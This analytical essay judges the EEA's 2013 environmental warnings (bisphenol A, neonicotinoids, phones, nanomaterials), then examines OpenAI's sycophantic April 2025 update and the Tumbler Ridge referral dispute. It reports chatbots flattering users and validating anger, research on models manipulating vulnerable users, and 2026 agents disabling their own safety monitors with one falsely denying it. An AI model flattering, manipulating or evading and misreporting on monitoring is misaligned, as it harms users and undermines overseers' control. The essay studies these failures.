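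The choice of limit greatly changes how risky ordinary exposure looks. Gies and Soto cite urine tests of German children, 95 per cent of whom took in no more than 370 nanograms per kilogram a day. A child at that level took in 1,850 times EFSA's limit but less than twice the German one. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies*, which Soto wrote with vom Saal, Antoniou and others, has since defended EFSA's side, objecting that earlier assessments relied on studies paid for by industry. But even the German limit is 20 times stricter than the one EFSA set in 2015, so the 2013 chapter was right that regulators had been too relaxed. Whether ordinary exposure harms people is still unsettled.

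The European Commission nevertheless banned BPA from materials that touch food in December 2024, extending a 2011 EU ban on its use in baby bottles. The new ban took effect for most products in July 2026, but a few uses, such as some cans, have until 2028. It also covers other hazardous bisphenols, because manufacturers had been replacing BPA with close chemical relatives that may act in the same way.

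### Neonicotinoid insecticides and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers usually apply as a seed coating. The growing plant absorbs the chemical and carries it in its sap, which protects the whole plant but also leaves traces in its pollen and nectar. French farmers first sowed sunflower seeds coated with one of them, Bayer's Gaucho, in 1994. That summer, beekeepers saw bees hovering in confusion in front of their hives, and many bees never came back.

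Maxim and van der Sluijs report in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees* that affected beekeepers lost 40 to 70 per cent of their usual sunflower honey and up to half of their hives over the winter, compared with a normal winter loss of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures came largely from beekeepers, including 20 who spoke to Maxim and van der Sluijs. Bayer's method could not measure the insecticide in plants below 10 parts per billion. When public laboratories began their own research, the agriculture ministry asked for the lowest possible detection limit, but "without going below" 10 parts per billion. Scientists using more sensitive methods later found 2 to 4 parts per billion in sunflower and maize pollen.

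France suspended Gaucho on sunflowers in January 1999 and on maize in 2004. But beekeepers continued to report sick bees after the first suspension. The bees could still have been picking up the insecticide from treated maize or from residues in the soil, or another new insecticide, fipronil, could have been poisoning them. Gaucho may also never have been the main cause.

The EU restricted three neonicotinoids, including the one in Gaucho, on crops that attract bees from December 2013. In 2018 it banned all outdoor use of the three. Bayer challenged the first restrictions and lost in the EU's General Court in 2018 and in its highest court in 2021. That year van der Sluijs (2021), in *Føre-var men alt for sent?*, called the EU ban "too little, too late". Many governments still let farmers use the insecticides under emergency permissions of up to 120 days, mostly for sugar beet. Beet growers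 argued that the risk was small because they harvest the crop before it flowers. In January 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that governments could not use such permissions for seeds treated with a product the EU had expressly banned.

The field evidence of harm is stronger for wild bees than for honeybees. In a Swedish experiment published in 2015, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues compared eight fields of treated oilseed rape with eight untreated ones. They found fewer wild bees near the treated fields, and bumblebee colonies there grew less, but they saw no clear effect on honeybee colonies. In a larger experiment published in 2017, which Bayer and Syngenta partly funded, honeybee colonies near treated fields in Hungary had 24 per cent fewer workers the following spring, while those in Germany suffered no lasting harm.

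The Dutch pesticide regulator describes the same difficulty in a memo on the European assessment (Ctgb, 2024). After the first step, a risk to bees remained possible for nearly every crop grown outside permanent greenhouses. The last step was inconclusive because, for many measures, some studies found harm and others found a negligible or positive effect. One explanation comes from a 2015 French study, in which honeybees that foraged near treated fields died sooner but their colonies made up the loss by raising more workers. Bumblebees live in much smaller colonies, so they may be less able to replace lost workers, and solitary bees have no colony to replace them.

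The warning counts as supported because reviewers broadly accept that these insecticides harm bees in the field. The honeybee losses that alarmed the French in 1994 remain harder to explain.

### Mobile phones and brain tumours

In 2009 the EEA called the evidence that mobile phones cause head tumours "very limited, and much contested", but strong enough to justify cheap precautions such as texting and using hands-free sets. The 2013 chapter, *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* by Hardell, Carlberg and Gee, went further and concluded that long-term use increased the risk of glioma, an often fatal brain tumour, and acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour of the nerve between the ear and the brain. The chapter was not an independent review, because Lennart Hardell had led many of the studies it relied on and David Gee had helped the EEA issue its earlier warning.

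In May 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic". The label means that the evidence was limited in people and less than sufficient in animals, and that the agency could not rule out chance or bias.

The agency relied mainly on studies that asked people with and without tumours how much they had used their phones. In Hardell's studies, the odds of glioma were 2.5 times as high among people who had used a mobile phone for more than ten years. The Interphone study, in 13 countries, found odds 1.4 times as high in the group with the heaviest use, about half an hour a day for ten years. But its regular users overall had odds about 19 per cent lower than other people. Phones are unlikely to prevent brain tumours, so bias probably distorted the results. People with a tumour may search their memories for a cause. Also, in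 some countries only about 40 per cent of the healthy people invited to take part in Interphone agreed.

A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization combined the results of 63 papers. It found that regular mobile phone users had almost exactly the same risk of glioma as other people, with no increase among those who had used phones for ten years or more. Hardell and colleagues had mentioned that an international study of patients aged 10 to 24 was under way. Its results, reported in 2022, showed no sign that phones caused tumours in young people either.

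COSMOS, a study of more than 250,000 people, avoided relying on sick people's memories by recording phone use before anyone fell ill. BfS, Germany's radiation protection office, says the study's results support the view that there is no reliable evidence of a greater risk, although the study had few cases of acoustic neuroma. Maria Feychting, one of the study's leaders, had been criticising Hardell's work since 1999, so neither side is neutral.

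Cancer registries provide another check. Suppose that a share *f* of the population has used phones for long enough to matter, and that this multiplies their risk by *r*. The overall rate of the tumour should then be

1 + *f*(*r* − 1)

times what it was before. If 80 per cent of adults are long-term users and their risk is 2.5 times as high, the rate should have more than doubled, to 2.2 times its old level. In the Nordic countries, the United States and Australia, glioma rates have risen slowly or not at all since phones became common. Hardell's estimate is therefore almost certainly too high. Registries can't exclude an effect as small as Interphone's. If half of adults have reached its heaviest level of use and their risk is 1.4 times as high, the overall rate would rise by 20 per cent, which changes in scanning and diagnosis could hide or imitate.

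Hardell and colleagues anticipated such comparisons, arguing that Sweden's registry misses cases, that brain tumours may take 15 to 45 years to appear, and that some studies wrongly counted users of cordless phones as unexposed. They also cited a 40 per cent rise in tumours of the brain and nervous system among Danish men between 2001 and 2010. The argument about delay is reasonable in general, as asbestos showed, but it cannot reconcile Hardell's own figure with these comparisons, because he reported the increase in people who had used phones for little more than ten years, and hundreds of millions of people passed that point long ago.

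The critics' best evidence now comes from animals. Another review for the World Health Organization, published in 2025, found that radio waves increased cancer in rats, with the strongest evidence for gliomas and a rare heart tumour. In one of the experiments it covered, American researchers exposed the rats' whole bodies for nine hours a day over two years, and the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed males. The animal results are a reason to continue the research, but the studies of people count for more, and on balance the evidence does not support the warning.

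Governments did little beyond giving advice, although France required sellers to supply a headset and Belgium banned phones designed for young children. The EEA's proposals were still defensible, because a headset costs so little that even a small probability of brain cancer justified using one.

### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where familiar substances can behave in new ways. A human hair, by comparison, is about 80,000 nanometres thick. *Nanotechnology*, by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues, cautiously warned that some of these materials might be dangerous and that regulators hardly knew where companies were using them. An inventory listed 1,317 consumer products in March 2011, but it could not show how much of any nanomaterial they contained.

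Carbon nanotubes worried people because under a microscope they look like asbestos. In 2008 researchers put several kinds into the body cavities of mice, whose lining resembles the tissue in which mesothelioma starts. Long tubes caused the same kind of inflammation as long asbestos fibres, while short ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of tube as possibly carcinogenic and said it could not classify the rest. In 2024 the EU adopted a rule that treats certain long, multi-walled tubes as presumed human carcinogens. Nobody has shown that nanotubes have caused cancer in workers, but if they act like asbestos it is too early to expect many cases.

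In a 1995 experiment that Hansen and colleagues cite, rats developed lung tumours after a long time breathing very fine particles of titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In 2020 the European Commission classed the powder as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled, and manufacturers sued. The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld the annulment in August 2025.

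The case depended partly on the density of the dust in the 1995 rat experiment. A rat that inhales more dust than its lungs can clear may develop tumours whatever the dust is made of, so the Commission's scientific advisers had to work out how full the rats' lungs had been. They used the density of single particles, but the particles had clumped together. Clumps are less dense and take up more room, so the lungs were probably fuller than the advisers thought. The General Court called the use of the single-particle density a manifest error, but it did not find that the powder was safe.

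Titanium dioxide was also a common food colouring, known as E171. In 2021 EFSA said that it could no longer consider the colouring safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned it from food the next year. An expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency reviewed it in 2023 and found no reason to set a limit on intake. The EU kept its ban despite little evidence that eating the pigment was harmful, but lost a warning label about breathing it, even though there was at least evidence of tumours in rats.

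Nanosilver, which kills bacteria, was the most common nanomaterial in the inventory. An American appeals court partly overturned one approval of it for textiles in 2013 and cancelled another in 2017, because the EPA had not shown that its decisions met the legal requirements. The EU has since banned one form of nanosilver from cosmetics, and since 2020 companies have had to give European regulators separate safety information on the nanoforms of their chemicals. The chapter's general warning counts as supported only because of the long nanotubes. A warning that some members of a huge family of materials may be dangerous is also likely to prove right.

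### Ships, rivers, crops and reactors

The chapter on ship paint covers the "booster biocides" that manufacturers turned to after the European Community restricted the toxic paint ingredient TBT in 1989. Most are weedkillers that stop algae from growing on hulls, and Price and Readman warned that they also damage the algae on which corals depend. The EU refused to approve one of the most harmful, cybutryne, in 2016, and a worldwide ban on it in ship paint began in January 2023. Other booster biocides are still on the market.

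Chemists first made ethinyl oestradiol, the synthetic hormone in most contraceptive pills, in 1938. Women on the pill excrete it, sewage works remove only part of it, and male fish downstream develop female characteristics. The evidence was already strong by 2013. Canadian researchers had added about five parts per trillion of the hormone to an experimental lake for three summers, and its minnows almost died out. The European Commission proposed a legal limit in 2012, but governments postponed the decision. In September 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the hormone in rivers and lakes, with a deadline of 2039.

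The EEA warned that invasive species were spreading faster and that nothing suggested they would stop. A UN-backed scientific panel confirmed this in 2023. It estimated that invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, and that this cost had at least quadrupled every decade since 1970. The EU adopted its first law on invasive species in 2014 and now bans the sale and release of more than 100 of them. Several of the banned species, including an Asian hornet that eats honeybees, have continued to spread.

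The chapter on genetically modified (GM) crops focused less on poisonous food than on farmers becoming dependent on a few patented crops and the chemicals sold with them. It also said that weak standards for assessing risk could make GM crops "a late lessons case in the making" (quoted in The Nature Institute, 2014). A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food, but it did find that weeds resistant to the accompanying weedkillers had become a major problem. The results are too mixed to say whether the chapter was right. More than half of EU governments have used a 2015 law to ban the growing of GM crops, although in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

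The remaining chapter followed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. In the European Environment Agency's *Part C Emerging issues*, Dorfman, Fucic and Thomas warned that illness might appear over the following 5 to 40 years, and that methods for estimating the probability of a reactor accident had "proven very limited". A UN scientific committee reported in 2021 that it knew of no cases where radiation had directly harmed residents' health, and that any future increase in cancer would probably be too small to detect. The claim about probabilities is harder to test because severe accidents are rare. The EU tightened its nuclear safety law in 2014 and now requires a full safety review of each reactor at least every ten years.

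### Counting the results

| Warning in 2013 | How firm | Evidence by 2026 | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A in food packaging | Firm | Open | Yes |
| Neonicotinoids and bees | Firm | Supported | Yes |
| Mobile phones and brain tumours | Firm | Not supported | No, mostly advice |
| Nanomaterials | Guarded | Supported for long nanotubes | Partly |
| Booster biocides in ship paint | Firm | Supported | Yes, for the best-known one |
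| Contraceptive hormone in rivers | Firm | Supported | Partly, and slowly |
| Invasive species | Firm | Supported | Partly |
| GM crops | Guarded | Open | Yes, in much of Europe |
| Nuclear accidents | Guarded | Open | Partly |

Later evidence supports five of the nine warnings and fails to support one. The other three are still open. Five out of six, or 83 per cent, is a good record, but six cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample of warnings, which they are not, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 36 to more than 99 per cent.

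The count also depends heavily on the scorer. A strict scorer could leave the bee warning open because the chapter was mainly about French honeybees, leave nanomaterials open until workers fall ill, and mark the GM crops warning as not supported because the food seems safe. That would give three supported, four open and two not supported. A generous scorer could accept EFSA's view of bisphenol A, count resistant weeds as support for the GM chapter, and keep the mobile phone warning open because of the results in rats. That would give seven supported, two open and none not supported.

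Some of the successes also required little foresight. By 2013 scientists broadly accepted the harm from invasive species, the contraceptive hormone and cybutryne, and the main question was what to do about it. Without those three, two of the remaining six warnings are supported, three are open and one is not supported. The firmness of a warning was also a poor guide to whether it would be supported, since the chapter on phones was about as firm as the one on bees.

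Governments did not consistently act most where the evidence was strongest. They took full action on two of the five warnings that the evidence supports, those about bees and ship paint, and on two of the three that remain unresolved, those about bisphenol A and GM crops. They were right to do little about phones.

The cost of acting explains more of the pattern. Can makers had other linings, paint makers had other biocides, and few European farmers grew GM crops, so bans in these cases were fairly cheap. Removing the contraceptive hormone from sewage is expensive. In 2012 Owen and Jobling, who wrote the EEA's chapter on it, estimated that upgrading the sewage works of England and Wales would cost £26 billion to £30 billion. A government could accept all the evidence about the fish and still decide that the upgrade cost too much, although better sewage treatment would also remove many other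 drugs from the water.

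## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

The EEA's 2013 warnings mostly concerned products already in use, but researchers described one fault of AI chatbots, which they called sycophancy, before ChatGPT existed. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even if it is false or bad for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later.

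### How training on approval produces flattery

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then usually train it on human feedback. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model writes many answers, the second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This rewards answers that people approve of, which are usually good but sometimes flattering.

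Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), compared the people who train powerful AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by how they behave during a trial, so he may easily choose a "Sycophant" who keeps him happy for now but ruins the company. Cotra argued by analogy and did not run an experiment.

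In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models repeated users' opinions more often, and that training on human feedback did not stop this and sometimes made it worse. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that result and extends it to Google's models. Most of these models correctly rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, but they tended to accept it if the user said they were a mathematics professor who agreed with it. The models did this less after extra training on examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion.

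Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of them wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers selected answers more strongly for predicted approval, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

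The closest warning came about five months before the update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easily manipulated, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiment showed that a few users who reward such answers could be enough to teach a model to give them, though simulated users can't show how often real people would reward them.

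### The decision to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explained the company's decision. The update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had no test that would show when this safeguard was failing.

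OpenAI used several kinds of check before the launch:

| Check | Result | Ability to detect flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Poor, because none of them measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Good | Poor, because they mostly concerned malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the update | Poor, because people often like flattery |
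| Expert testers who talked with the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off | Better, but their concern was vague |

OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that nobody had explicitly flagged it in this round of hands-on testing. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

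Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported a more specific version of the warning in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the trial had preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had created a channel to discuss sycophancy. The employees' account and the company's could both be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a test result. If the employees are right, though, the testers had identified the hazard, and the company's description understates their warning.

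Users noticed the flattery within hours. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found the update "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". On Sunday 27 April, it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

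The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even small changes. It also said it would block a launch if testers' impressions pointed to bad behaviour, even if user trials looked good. That was the most important change, because it reduced the proof a worried tester had to provide.

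The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in a message that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Evidence of harm

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said in 51 per cent of cases that the writer was not at fault. In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Those who talked with the flattering one were about 25 per cent surer that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per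 cent better, which helps explain how OpenAI's update could do well in a user trial. The experiment measured people's intentions straight afterwards, so it is only indirect evidence about their later behaviour.

The evidence on more serious harm is weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway, and these cases can't show how many more did because of the chatbot. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't show the cause either.

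By November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counted eight by the following February, all alleging that the model's excessive affirmation had contributed to suicides and other crises. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, brought the best-known case. He had talked with ChatGPT about suicide since March 2025, and it sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so his case concerns GPT-4o more generally. The April version was in full use for about three days, and most of the alleged harm involves versions that OpenAI kept for months.

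In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusions more often. Some users said they had lost a friend, and the company brought the old model back for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The OECD connects the removal with the lawsuits, whereas OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had gained the warmth people missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

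### Numbers against judgement

The April launch is a case of institutional ignorance. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of its pre-launch checks. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers. The user trial was especially weak evidence of whether the update was better or just more flattering, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result. Either kind of update would have done well.

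Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 updates are badly sycophantic, and that 90 of those and 720 of the other 900 do well in a user trial. Of the 810 successful updates, 90, or 11 per cent, are sycophantic, so a good trial result barely changes the probability of sycophancy from the original 10 per cent. Now suppose that testers would call 60 per cent of the successful sycophantic updates "off", but only 20 per cent of the other successful ones. Of the 198 updates they call "off", 54, or 27 per cent, are sycophantic, so in this example the testers' vague remark is better evidence of sycophancy than the more precise trial result.

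Still, there is a good case for OpenAI's decision, given what it knew that day. Like the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch, the testers could not quantify their concern, and people often dislike a change of tone simply because it is new. The company expected the update to be subtle and could withdraw it within days if something went wrong, which was never possible with lead in the soil.

Earlier research was also less worrying about OpenAI's products than about others. Wei and colleagues had noticed no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT in preliminary experiments, and Sharma and colleagues found GPT-4 the most robust of their five assistants when users suggested wrong answers. A standard sycophancy test might not have caught the problem either, because most measured whether a model agreed with a stated fact or opinion, not whether it encouraged someone's anger or reckless plans. The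 manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse on these tests than they had before the training.

This defence is a better excuse for OpenAI's uncertainty than for its decision to launch. Being able to withdraw an update does little for somebody who has already acted on its advice. OpenAI could have taken a few days to have testers ask the new version for advice on bad plans and compare its answers with the old version's. It also had other reasons to be careful. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The same month, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but some of the researchers suggested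 reminding users to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues considered the study too small, and that nothing came of the idea for months.

### Foreseeing the kind of failure and foreseeing its details

OpenAI worked out a probable cause of the April failure within a week, but could not do so for two incidents it reported on 20 October 2026. Both involved agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the systems that monitored for misbehaviour, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied doing so.

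The company suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or particularly prone to evading monitoring. Clearer instructions might be enough to correct overzealousness, but not a tendency to evade monitoring.

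Researchers had foreseen this kind of failure too. Cotra wrote in 2021 that models trained on approval might learn to lie, cover up bad news and tamper with the cameras or sensors people use to check on them, in order to make results look good. The agents of 2026 seem instead to have started from an overly broad reading of an ordinary instruction, although nobody yet knows whether that is the whole explanation.

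Researchers can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing its details, such as what will trigger it, in which product and with what effects. With the flattering update, they had foreseen the kind of failure and some of the details, since Williams and colleagues had even used the same type of rating. They had not foreseen that several apparently useful changes would together weaken OpenAI's main safeguard. With the agents, they had foreseen little more than the kind of failure.

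A warning's missing details excuse inaction only if a precaution depended on them. OpenAI could have tested for flattery without knowing which change would cause it. Developers can also put a monitoring system's controls out of an AI agent's reach without knowing why the agent might switch the system off. But some warnings are too general to act on. A prediction that AI will fail somehow is almost certain to come true, yet developers can't use it to decide what to test.

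Developers need other methods for details that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks encountered "novel failures" that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, made new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to learn as long as the first failures are mild.

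On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a broader search for problems that its tests don't cover. It uses AI models to review past conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. This method could easily miss another flattering update, because flattery tends to improve people's mood.

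## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and warnings raised by automated systems

OpenAI monitors conversations for signs that a user may hurt somebody else. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, and the company banned the account without reporting it. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

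### What is agreed and what is disputed

OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the ban public on 21 February. Five days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government how the company had handled the account. The automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. The company discovered only after the shooting that the ban had not kept the user off ChatGPT.

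About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. In April Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not contacted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

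Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman that month, and 30 people who had been at the school followed on 2 September, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants its recovery costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations. The two sides disagree on three main points:

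| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous did the account look in June 2025? | The safety team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | Reviewers did not identify credible and imminent planning |
| Who made the decision? | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team, and Altman approved | The head of global affairs was not involved, and public relations played no part |
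| Has the company changed enough? | It has taken no meaningful steps, according to the province's attorney general | It has loosened its criteria and would report the same account today |

The first disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because reviewers could have thought the threat credible but not imminent. The second is more serious because, if the plaintiffs are right, managers concerned with the company's image overruled the specialists. But the plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", which in law means they believe it but cannot yet prove it. If a court orders OpenAI to hand over internal documents, they could settle the question, as such documents did for the tobacco companies.

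OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health services (motions quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Premier Eby complained that the September suits were filed because OpenAI had left mediation.

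### The trouble with requiring imminence

OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was an "imminent and credible" risk of serious physical harm to others. Even when strong evidence makes a threat credible, the requirement that it be imminent rules out many early warnings. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June. But a user planning violence has no reason to tell a chatbot the date. If reviewers treat silence about timing as a sign that nothing will happen soon, they repeat the mistake British officials made over BSE, when they took a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety.

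OpenAI has since changed its test for referrals. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible" but allows a referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

O'Leary wrote that this work had begun "several months ago", and Global News could not get the company to say exactly when the criteria changed. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, reviewing accounts banned earlier might have led to a report in time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI would review old cases under the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

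### Why nearly all the flags are false

If OpenAI reported every account its system flags for violence, most of the reports could be about people who are not planning an attack, even if the system were very accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1 billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else, which is about 100,000 people. About one in 1,100 of the people it flags is planning an attack.

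In general, if *b* is the share of users who are planning an attack, *s* the share of those whom the detector catches and *f* the share of other users whom it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are real is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the false flags outnumber the real ones unless *f* is tiny too. For half of this detector's flags to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than 90 people in a billion.

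A flag is still useful. It raises the chance that a given user is planning an attack about 9,000-fold, from one in 10 million to roughly one in 1,100. That is enough to justify having somebody read the conversation, but not an arrest, because the user is still almost certainly harmless.

Suppose reviewers do this, and that they recognise 80 of the 90 real planners and clear 99 per cent of the innocent people. If the police then spend ten hours on each report, the two policies compare as follows:

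| | Report every flag | Report after human review |
|---|---|---|
| People reported | 100,090 | 1,080 |
| Real planners among them | 90 | 80 |
| Innocent people among them | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are real | 0.09% | 7.4% |
| Police time | About 1 million hours | 10,800 hours |

Handling the reports would take about 550 officers a year without review, compared with six after review. Fourteen people could do the review at 15 minutes a flag.

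The reviewers also dismiss ten real planners. Reporting those ten as well would mean reporting another 99,000 innocent people. At $100 an hour, the extra police work would cost about $99 million. A government might gladly pay that to prevent ten massacres, but the police would have to find the ten planners among 99,010 people whom trained reviewers had thought harmless. The police might sometimes do better than the reviewers, since they can check gun licences and earlier complaints. But after several hundred pointless visits, most officers would probably stop expecting to find anything.

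Innocent people would also be harmed, including novelists, people frightened by the news and people in distress. An unexpected police visit can itself turn dangerous. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, adds in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that the same duty could spread to emails, text messages and stored documents, so that companies would monitor almost everything people write. He thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it.

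These are strong objections to reporting every flag, but much weaker objections to reporting only the cases that worry trained reviewers. A 7 per cent chance is very weak evidence on the European Environment Agency's scale of proof, but it is enough for the police to check whether someone has access to guns. If some of OpenAI's staff did recommend a report, the Tumbler Ridge account had already passed the review that removes most false alarms.

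### Referrals after the shooting

OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how often its referrals are right.

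In two cases, referrals by OpenAI led to arrests. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of planning violence against his son and police officers, and held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversations. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who was arrested after a referral over threats to a former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, although his lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have. The second referral looks better justified than the first, but nobody can know whether either man would have attacked anyone, because a successful intervention prevents the attack that would have confirmed the warning.

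OpenAI reports far more child-safety cases than planned attacks. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, and software can recognise known images almost without error. Those reports mostly concern material that already exists, whereas reporting a planned attack requires predicting what a person will do.

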